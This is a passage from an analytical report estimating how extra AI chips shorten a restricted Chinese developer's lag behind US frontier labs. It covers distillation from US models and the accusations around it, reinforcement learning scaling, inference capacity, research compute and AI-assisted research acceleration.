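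A more recent comparison is much less favorable to distillation. In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models with distillation and with reinforcement learning, and counted every operation. When the teacher was a separate, stronger model, reinforcement learning generally achieved higher accuracy for the same compute. In one test, a 4-billion-parameter student reached 46% on a coding benchmark through reinforcement learning. With distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, it peaked at 29% after more than 100 times as much compute.

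Distillation can take more compute per token than reinforcement learning because it also requires running the teacher. By the study's accounting, reinforcement learning takes 10 operations per student parameter for each token, and distillation adds two per teacher parameter. With a student of 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher of 32 billion, distillation takes nearly five times as much compute per token. Distilled students also wrote longer and longer answers, which added to the compute.

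Liu and colleagues did find a 50-fold saving when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already gone through reinforcement learning. That figure excludes the compute used to train the copy. A follower also can't get such a copy from a rival, so this saving isn't available to it. But distillation can help a developer combine its own specialist models. Training separate specialists in mathematics and coding and distilling them into one model took 42% less compute than training one model on both subjects. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 both combine specialists this way, so "distillation" in a Chinese developer's report doesn't necessarily mean copying a US model.

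None of these experiments measures how much compute a leading Chinese developer saves by training on text from a closed US model. A large saving in post-training compute would also be a smaller share of the total, which includes pretraining. If distillation cuts post-training compute tenfold, the developer's overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.1 when post-training would otherwise take 10% of total compute, and by a factor of 1.8 when it would take half.

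### Adding distillation to the model

The effective-compute formula can include distillation as an extra multiplier, m:

E = m × A × C

The multiplier should shrink as the follower approaches the teacher, because there is less left to learn. A simple way to represent this is:

m = (E_T ÷ E_F)^θ

E_T is the teacher's effective compute, and E_F is the effective compute the follower would have without distillation. θ, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of the logarithmic gap between them that distillation closes. At θ = 0 distillation has no effect, and at θ = 1 the follower matches the teacher regardless of its own compute. This functional form is an assumption, and θ has to be guessed.

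Suppose a developer has a tenth of the leaders' compute and equally good methods, and can train on their best model. Without distillation, it is 10.6 months behind in the reference case. If distillation doubles its efficiency, θ is 0.3 and the gap falls to 7.4 months. The developer then triples its chips. It is now closer to the teacher, so m falls from 2 to 1.4:

| Assumption about distillation | Gap before chips | Gap after tripling compute | Months bought |
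|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 months | 5.6 months | 5.1 |
| Always doubles efficiency | 7.4 months | 2.4 months | 5.1 |
| Weakens near the teacher | 7.4 months | 3.9 months | 3.5 |

Because the multiplier weakens, the chips add 30% fewer months than they would if it were constant. They partly replace an advantage that the developer was already getting from the teacher. A constant multiplier would shorten the lag without changing how many months the chips add.

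The multiplier is also temporary, because the leaders keep improving and a follower needs outputs from newer models to keep the same benefit. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that when the company released a new model, the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. If the leaders keep their best model private, E_T refers to a weaker one.

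An analyst should add m only if the estimate of A excludes distillation, because otherwise distillation is counted twice. Epoch AI counts distillation as part of software progress, and an estimate of a follower's efficiency based on its finished models already includes any gain from training on another model's outputs.

### When distillation needs more chips

Anthropic argues that distillation and chips are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. On this view, developers need advanced chips to extract and use a rival's outputs at scale, so export controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training.

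The amount of text suggests that training on it isn't the main constraint. Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges by MiniMax and Moonshot. Lambert estimates that these would contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V4 for one pass over 400 billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 1% of DeepSeek-V4's pretraining compute. Generating the text would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP on the US company's chips if the teacher model used 100 billion parameters for each token.

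The surrounding research probably takes more compute. Lambert notes that some teachers' outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, so developers have to experiment with which outputs to collect and how to use them. They also have to filter the outputs and usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student generates its own attempts.

In an extreme case, a developer might have too few chips to benefit from distillation until a new shipment arrived. In the example, tripling its compute would then reduce the gap from 10.6 months to 3.9, a gain of 6.7 months instead of 3.5. This is unlikely for developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which already have enough compute to train large models and experiment with them, so distillation is probably more of a substitute for compute in their case. Lambert calls it a shortcut to more compute, because a company that can't buy enough chips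 to generate its own training data can pay for a rival's outputs instead.

### Whether a student can overtake its teacher

Experiments show that a student model can outperform its teacher, so a follower that relies on distillation is not strictly limited to the leader's level. Some of the students that Busbridge and colleagues trained predicted text better than their teachers. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters overtook a teacher with 8 billion on logic puzzles. Liu and colleagues saw one student beat its teacher by 11 percentage points in mathematics.

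These cases are narrower than a race between leading developers. The puzzle result comes from a single task, and the teacher in the mathematics experiment was a version of the student. In a commercial example from Lambert, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of its largest model, Claude Opus. Lambert attributes that lead largely to distillation from Opus, but Anthropic had access to both models and plenty of compute for further training.

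A follower could also learn coding from one teacher and mathematics from another, and end up better overall than either teacher. Experiments with specialist models by Liu and colleagues show that this can work, at least when a developer trains all the teachers itself.

To surpass the best available teacher at a particular skill, a follower generally has to add something of its own, such as reinforcement learning or better data. That takes compute, and the leaders have more of it. An analyst can therefore reasonably let m fall to 1 at the teacher's level, as long as they don't treat that level as a ceiling.

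### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms of service by using Claude to improve their own models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax's and Moonshot's requests mostly involved coding and using software tools, while DeepSeek's included reasoning and grading. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), which covers a White House warning in April, reports that OpenAI made similar accusations.

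The joint advisory that three US security agencies issued in September named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the first three companies, according to MeriTalk, a US government technology news site. The agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that the agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

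In Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce responds that distillation is a neutral technique that US companies also use, and accuses Washington of a double standard. Chen and Li also object that the advisory gave no evidence. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on its November investigation.

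Even if the counts are accurate, they measure how much text the companies collected, not how much their models improved. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a major model. The other two companies collected an estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could matter more. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open US model, was trained on a dataset of about 20 billion tokens at a similar stage.

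A US official told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, giving engineering, algorithms, data and model design as much credit as distillation. Toner also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main factor, though the public evidence leaves its contribution unclear.

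Beren Millidge argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that developers mostly use distilled text to give a model a starting point for reinforcement learning, which then produces the large gains from the model's own attempts. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason without that starting point, though less efficiently. This is good evidence that a developer can manage without distillation, but weaker evidence that distillation saves little compute, and the saving is what matters to a company short of chips.

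The timing of model releases limits how far distillation can substitute for compute. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have been a teacher for Kimi K3. Lambert also notes that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and expects distillation to matter less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

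### What a crackdown would change

If US companies could cut off distillation completely, the developer in the example would fall back to a gap of 10.6 months. How much it lost would depend on how much distillation had been helping:

| Efficiency gain from distillation | Gap with access | Increase in gap if access ends | Months bought by tripling compute, with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 10.2 months | 0.4 months | 4.9 |
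| 2× | 7.4 months | 3.2 months | 3.5 |
| 4× | 4.2 months | 6.4 months | 2.0 |

Once access ends, tripling the compute adds 5.1 months of progress in every row. If distillation explains most of China's catch-up, extra chips should therefore add relatively little while access lasts and considerably more after a crackdown. A crackdown hardly changes the estimate if Millidge is right.

A real crackdown would probably have a smaller effect than the table implies. Developers keep the outputs they have already collected, and they can use open-weight models as teachers or switch to other companies' models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot switched companies as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Chinese companies could also pay human experts to write training examples, as US companies do. Interconnected's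 *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies, which have more data of their own.

Better safeguards against distillation may already have delayed one Chinese model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, cites people familiar with Z.AI's plans who say the company missed a November target for its GLM-5.5 model. One of them blamed the delay partly on the safeguards. Z.AI then hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but new US limits on overseas computing could push that into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. These are anonymous accounts of company plans, but they suggest losing compute would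 cause longer delays than the safeguards have caused so far.

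## Using the new chips for reinforcement learning and inference

The months formula suits a developer that uses new chips for larger pretraining runs. A developer can instead use them for reinforcement learning or inference, where an H100e count is a poorer measure of their value. The developer may also be doing so little reinforcement learning that the shipment increases it many times over.

### How reinforcement learning uses chips

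Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on mathematics. At each step, the model received 512 problems and wrote 16 answers to each, with up to 16,384 tokens per answer. Each step therefore produced 8,192 answers and up to 134 million tokens, and the main runs lasted 200 steps. Software scored the answers, and the algorithm then made the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the average for the same problem. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them, even though generating them used chip time. An attempt at an agent task may involve editing a program and running its tests many times, so it takes longer than answering a mathematics problem.

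Writing the answers can take more time than learning from them, even though writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token and learning takes about six. The model writes tokens one after another, and for each one the chips have to read its parameters from memory. When the model learns from a finished answer, the chips can process all the tokens together. If the chips reach 5% of their peak speed when writing and 30% when learning, writing takes two-thirds of the combined time.

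This is why memory bandwidth matters so much. A model with 50 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 50 gigabytes. At the bandwidths SemiAnalysis lists, an H100 takes about 15 milliseconds to read it once, an H200 takes 10 and a B200 takes 6. Processing many attempts at once helps because each read of the parameters then produces many tokens, but the chip must still read the stored text for each attempt.

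### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores rise with reinforcement learning compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. At C_mid the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000. Those scores were on mathematics problems similar to the ones used in training.

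The table shows how tripling the compute changes the score at different points on such a curve. The starting score of 20% and the ceiling of 60% are illustrative, and B is 2, close to the estimate for the study's best method.

| Compute before tripling | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 20.4% | 23.3% | 2.9 points |
| 0.5 × C_mid | 28.0% | 47.7% | 19.7 points |
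| 3 × C_mid | 56.0% | 59.5% | 3.5 points |
| 10 × C_mid | 59.6% | 60.0% | 0.4 points |

A developer with little reinforcement learning compute can therefore gain far more from the same proportional increase than one near the ceiling, as long as it has enough compute to reach the steep part of the curve.

Developers can raise the ceiling. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer that reaches a plateau can therefore use new chips to train a bigger model instead of prolonging the same run.

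It is hard to predict when a run will flatten. Cheng and colleagues fitted two curves to their results, one with a ceiling and one that rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. They then extended the training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the curve without a ceiling, but a version trained on mathematics and coding flattened.

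### How a small base changes the months

DeepSeek's R1, for example, started from a small base. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that its reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of the compute for pretraining DeepSeek-V3. Khatri and colleagues give a much lower figure of 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining, for an experimental version called R1-Zero. If R1 took a similar number of hours, Epoch AI's estimate is probably too high, because the chips would have had to run at over 80% of their peak 8-bit speed to reach it.

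Even at the higher figure, a developer uses only 0.2 units of compute for reinforcement learning for every 1 unit it uses for pretraining. If it triples its total from 1.2 to 3.6 units and leaves pretraining unchanged, reinforcement learning grows from 0.2 to 2.6 units, a factor of 13. A developer that had already split its compute equally between the two would get only a fivefold increase from the same tripling.

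If a skill depended only on reinforcement learning, the first developer's k would be 13, and the formula would give 11.8 months in the reference case instead of 5.1. This is an upper limit, because the gains from reinforcement learning also depend on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning on small language models that play chess. Models that had pretrained on more games generally improved faster under reinforcement learning. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning also rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A model with a billion parameters showed a similar link between pretraining and later gains in mathematics. The pattern suggests that a developer with three times the chips should expand both stages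 and put a growing share into reinforcement learning, although the chess budgets were only about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4.

The growth rate in the formula may need changing too. OpenAI used ten times as much reasoning training for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier. Epoch AI expected that pace to last only until reasoning training reached the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow no faster than training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year. At the leaders' earlier pace, a 13-fold increase in reinforcement learning was worth only about 4.5 months, before counting any improvement in their algorithms. A shipment therefore buys the most time when the leaders have finished this rapid scale-up and the restricted developer has not. It is unclear whether Chinese developers are still in that position,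 because R1 dates from January 2025 and figures for later models are scarce.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord was pessimistic about further gains from scaling reinforcement learning. He calculated from OpenAI's charts that raising a model's score on AIME, the mathematics competition, from 20% to 80% took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Early increases added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started from a tiny base. Once a company uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies its total training compute by 5.5. xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached that point in July 2025.

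Progress continued in the year after Ord wrote. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's capability index in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this is higher than an earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. We can't tell from the score how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, and better data or algorithms could have made up for weak returns to compute.

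### Thinking longer and running more agents

A developer can also use chips to get better results from a model it has already trained, most simply by letting the model reason for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1 far outperformed GPT-4o on science and mathematics without much more training compute, because its reasoning training let it spend more time on each question. Ord found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised its score on a version of AIME from roughly 20% to 80% by writing 100 times as many tokens.

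Another way is to have several agents attempt the same task and keep the best result. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures the benefit in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, the best of the 11 is ten times as likely to come from the first side. The calculation assumes that somebody can recognize the best attempt, which is easy if a program must pass a set of tests but harder if the task is to write a strategy paper.

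The gains from training and from repeated attempts partly overlap, so an analyst shouldn't simply add them together. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, reinforcement learning often made a model more likely to solve a problem on the first try but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 tries. One exception was a planning task that the original model rarely solved, where training raised the first-try success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the rate over 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%.

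Ord found that OpenAI's o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. Since o3 had about ten times the reinforcement learning compute, a tenfold increase in that training improved the score about as much as a threefold increase in inference.

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference on every task. Suppose a company spent R on reinforcement learning and spends S a year on serving its model. Scaling up the training tenfold would cost an extra 9R, while using three times as many tokens per task would cost an extra 2S a year. Over one year, the two options cost the same when S is 4.5 times R, so a company that spends more than that on serving should prefer more training. A government agency that needs answers to a few hard problems might prefer longer reasoning.

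The recurring cost is visible in the prices customers pay. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the quality-adjusted price of AI services fell by about half each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

If a shipment triples a developer's inference capacity and the number of tasks stays the same, each task can use three times as many tokens. At Ord's exchange rate, that matches the tenfold increase in training between o1 and o3, which OpenAI achieved in four months. The ordinary formula gives 5.1 months for a tripling, which is fairly close, but one pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule.

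However, the change would hardly affect scores on a capability index. A benchmark has at most a few thousand questions, and a developer already has enough chips to run long reasoning on those. The extra chips would mainly let the developer serve more users with the same quality of answer or run more agents at once.

### Counting chips for training and for inference

The same chips can equal a different number of B300s for training than for inference. One forecast put the chips China would acquire in 2026 at about 320,000 B300-equivalents for training (90% range 150,000 to 600,000) and 670,000 for inference. The B300 is an updated B200 with about the same 8-bit speed and bandwidth. The training estimate is based on the assumption that legally imported H200s would supply about 60% of the compute, so it may be too high now that Nvidia has stopped selling AI chips to China.

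The inference count is larger partly because older chips lag less in bandwidth than in arithmetic speed. An H200 has about 40% of a B300's 8-bit speed but 60% of its bandwidth, which would make the inference count 1.5 times the other. In the forecast it is 2.1 times, so the forecast probably includes other adjustments.

An analyst who uses an inference count has to apply it to the existing stock as well. At 2.5 H100e each, 320,000 B300s are 800,000 H100e. Adding them to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside China gives a k of 1.44, or 1.7 months. Replacing 320,000 with 670,000 in this calculation would give 3.0 months, but most of the increase would be an error, because many of the chips already in China would also count for more on an inference basis.

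Newer measurements suggest that bandwidth overstates the older chips' capacity relative to newer ones. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, Epoch AI's measure of capacity for running agents. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the index's growth factor was about 1.8 times that of 8-bit compute, so newer chips can run more agents at the same arithmetic speed. A state that kept adding the same old chips would miss that improvement, so a rival with ten times its H100e could end up with about 18 times its capacity for agents.

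NVIDIA claims an even larger advantage for its newest systems. It says its GB300 system, which links 72 chips, handles up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 when running DeepSeek-V4. This is the manufacturer's best case at a particular level of service, and it measures performance per unit of power, so it doesn't mean that one chip replaces 20. But it helps explain why a single chip's bandwidth is a poor predictor of how large agent systems perform.

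Chinese chips also look weaker on this kind of comparison. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* estimates that one B300 has roughly the inference capacity of three to five of Huawei's Ascend chips. On bandwidth alone, a B300 would equal about two and a half Ascend 910Cs. The test behind the estimate favored Nvidia, with shorter prompts, faster settings and software tuned for its chips, so the true ratio may be toward the lower end of the three-to-five range.

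The figure of 670,000 B300-equivalents probably overstates how useful the H200s are for serving agents. It may be more accurate for reinforcement learning, where no user is waiting for the answers, so a developer can run many attempts at once on slower chips.

### Whether serving users is the main shortage

Some figures support the claim that Chinese developers lack chips mainly for serving users. ChinaTalk estimated that China's AI activity required at least about 558,000 H100e. Training and research needed only 128,000 of these, which leaves 430,000, or 77%, for serving. At 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, 128,000 H100e could complete DeepSeek-V4's pretraining in about a day and a half. No single Chinese developer has all those chips, but the country has plenty for a pretraining run of that size.

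One weakness of the argument is that ChinaTalk started from the models that Chinese developers actually trained. A company with too few chips trains smaller models and runs less reinforcement learning, so a low share for training could be a result of the shortage. That share doesn't show how much training the developers would do if they had more chips.

Serving capacity is also short outside China. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that worldwide demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. US companies also have to divide their chips between serving customers and training, although they have many more chips. The effect on China's lag depends on how differently the two countries make that choice, which we can't infer from a shortage of serving capacity in one country.

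Even if serving is the tightest constraint, imported chips may go to training. Blablová and Rahman expect Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because software for Chinese chips is less reliable. A developer could train on a new shipment from Nvidia and move the Ascend chips it had been training on to serving. Its training compute would then grow by less than the shipment, because it would lose the Ascends' contribution.

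The effect of the choice on months bought is large. Suppose a developer has 200,000 H100e, with 150,000 serving users and 50,000 for training and experiments. It receives another 50,000:

| Use of the new capacity | Increase in training compute (k) | Months bought |
|---|---|---|
| All for serving | 1.0 | 0 |
| Divided as before | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| All for training | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The first row understates the benefit to a company, since more customers bring in revenue that can pay for later training. But if serving capacity is what Chinese developers lack most, they are likely to use much of a shipment to serve users, and the standard estimate of one month would be too high for the next model they train. A government that wanted a more capable model quickly could order developers to use the chips for training instead, which would leave less capacity for people waiting to use the current model.

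## Using the new chips for research experiments

Before a company trains a model for release, it uses a lot of compute to test ideas in smaller runs, generate training data and train models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.AI and 22.6% at MiniMax, over periods that ended in 2025. MiniMax's figure includes a rough guess for its video models and would be about 12% without them. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2025.

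A shipment of chips can speed up the search for better algorithms as well as allow larger training runs. The months formula accounts only for the larger runs, because it leaves algorithmic efficiency, A, unchanged. The size of a final run also depends partly on how a developer divides its compute. A developer that uses 10% of its research compute for final runs could double that amount by cutting the compute for its other research by a ninth.

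MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments than leaders, but Z.AI's share does not. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

Research output, R, depends on the compute available for experiments, X, and on research labor, L:

R = F(X, L)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. If σ is 2, a company minimizing its costs will use four times as much compute per researcher. If σ is zero, the amount won't change, because each researcher needs a fixed quantity of compute and has no use for more. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

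Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the pay, headcount and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When they measured X in operations, σ was 2.58. At that value, researchers could do a lot to make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully. When they measured X as the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that no number of researchers can replace a missing experiment.

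The two results differ because training runs grew so much over the decade. Operations became far cheaper relative to researchers, and companies used many more of them per researcher, which looks like substituting compute for researchers. But an experiment near the frontier also needed more operations every year, so its cost rose faster than researchers' pay. On this reading, companies bought more compute because their experiments got bigger, and the added compute did not replace researchers.

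Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research compute at only one company in one year, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they accept that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final runs in 2024, although the two ratios may use different definitions of training. Calculating compute prices another way lowers the first estimate to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements.

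### How many months the experiments add

A version with σ equal to 1 is a convenient compromise. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include one in which algorithmic efficiency eventually settles into this relationship with research:

A ∝ R^r, where R = X^(1 − w) × L^w

Here w is the weight of labor in research, and r measures how much efficiency rises with research output. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so a one-time increase in research speeds up progress for a while and then leaves efficiency at a higher level. If a shipment multiplies both training and research compute by k, and the number of researchers stays the same, then:

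months bought = 12 × [1 + r(1 − w)] × ln k ÷ ln G

Whitfill and colleagues take r as 0.95 and w as 0.67 from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. For a developer that triples its compute in the reference case:

| What limits research | Eventual gain in efficiency | Months bought |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers alone (w = 1) | None | 5.1 |
| Both (w = 0.67) | 1.4× | 6.7 |
| Compute alone (w = 0) | 2.8× | 9.9 |

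The first 5.1 months come from larger training runs and the rest from better algorithms, which take longer to arrive. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of months when compute grows at its recent pace, but the half-life would be longer in a state whose compute grows slowly. The extra gain also applies only to methods the developer finds for itself, because it can copy the leaders' methods whether or not it has more chips for experiments.

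The last row may not apply even if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right. If progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, a developer that triples the size of its training runs must also triple the size of its experiments. It can then run no more experiments than before, and the chips add 5.1 months of progress. To run more, it would have to train smaller models than the new chips allow.

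### What happens when compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker built their model for the opposite case, in which compute growth slows. They measure progress by an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. At 50% reliability, the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

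Their main forecast assumes that compute is the only limit on algorithmic research, so w is zero and extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. It also assumes that training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, and that the horizon keeps rising as a constant power of effective compute. Under these assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

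They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay would be seven years, because that milestone is further off, so more of the progress toward it falls in the period of slower growth.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. The horizon rose fairly steadily with compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. If the flattening is real, the delays get much longer, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two. Adding researchers back into the model changes the results less, since halving compute growth would still cut the horizon's growth by about 45%.

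By the same reasoning, chip controls slow a restricted state's AI progress more than the simple formula implies. Suppose controls halve the growth rate of the state's compute on a logarithmic scale, from 4.5× a year to 2.1×. The state would then make 8.5 months of frontier progress a year if its algorithms kept improving threefold a year, but only six months if its algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to its compute growth.

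### When AI does the research

The assumption that extra researchers make no difference already looks doubtful at one leading company. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

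The size of the speed-up is less certain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4× when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

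If the estimate is right, AI must have increased the output of Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the result:

- Algorithms are only part of overall progress, so they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
- If labor and experiments matter equally and the compute for experiments keeps to its old path, labor has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
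- Since ideas have meanwhile become harder to find, the current figure may be around ten.

Cotra calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which is close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In the reference case the requirement is slightly higher, because doubling the overall pace without faster growth in compute would require algorithms to improve 3.4 times as fast.

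*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI deserves less credit for that acceleration. A company whose researchers start producing more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. If Anthropic increased its compute in proportion to the ideas, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, since experiments are a separate use of chips. However, the argument infers what Anthropic did from its incentives. The question matters for export policy because the more the acceleration depended on experiments, the harder it would be for a developer without chips to reproduce it.

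Estimates of how much research could speed up without new chips come from models. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, considered a case in which AI expands the pool of research talent a thousandfold and every AI researcher is as productive as the best humans. With compute fixed, progress would be only 25 times as fast. Cotra's assumption that labor and compute matter equally gives a similar figure of 32 times.

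A restricted developer with two to four times as much human talent as its rival would have a real advantage, though not enough to cancel out a tenfold shortage of compute. The AI Futures Project understates this when it concludes that China would barely benefit from such a lead over the United States. If a thousandfold increase in talent yields a 25-fold gain, and the returns are the same at every scale, a fourfold increase yields a 1.9-fold gain. If the compute shortage limits progress more as talent grows, the first fourfold increase yields even more.

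### Two opposite effects on months bought

A given shipment gains a state fewer months when the frontier advances faster. METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the pace squares G, from 13.5 to 182. If the whole frontier sped up that much, tripling a state's compute would gain it 2.5 months instead of 5.1, before counting any benefit to research. At 1.4 times the old pace, it would gain 3.6 months.

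Automation also makes chips more useful, because a developer can use them to run researchers as well as experiments. In the formula, labor then grows with compute, and r(1 − w) becomes r. The table shows the value of tripling compute, including the eventual gain in algorithms:

| Who does the research | Frontier at the reference pace | Frontier at twice that pace |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 6.7 months | 3.3 months |
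| AI running on the developer's chips | 9.9 months | 4.9 months |

If automated research replaces human research and the frontier's pace doubles, the gain from the new chips falls from 6.7 months to 4.9. But this result depends on how much the frontier has accelerated. If it moves at 1.4 times the old pace, the gain with automated research would be 7.1 months, slightly more than before AI could help with research.

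Better algorithms may also let each chip run more AI researchers, who then find further improvements. Whitfill and Wu include this feedback in their model. If the number of AI researchers per chip rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, the gain increases from 4.9 months to 9.2, although the extra months take longer to arrive. If r were above about 1.5, improvements would lead to ever faster improvement (a "software intelligence explosion"), and the formula would give no finite answer.

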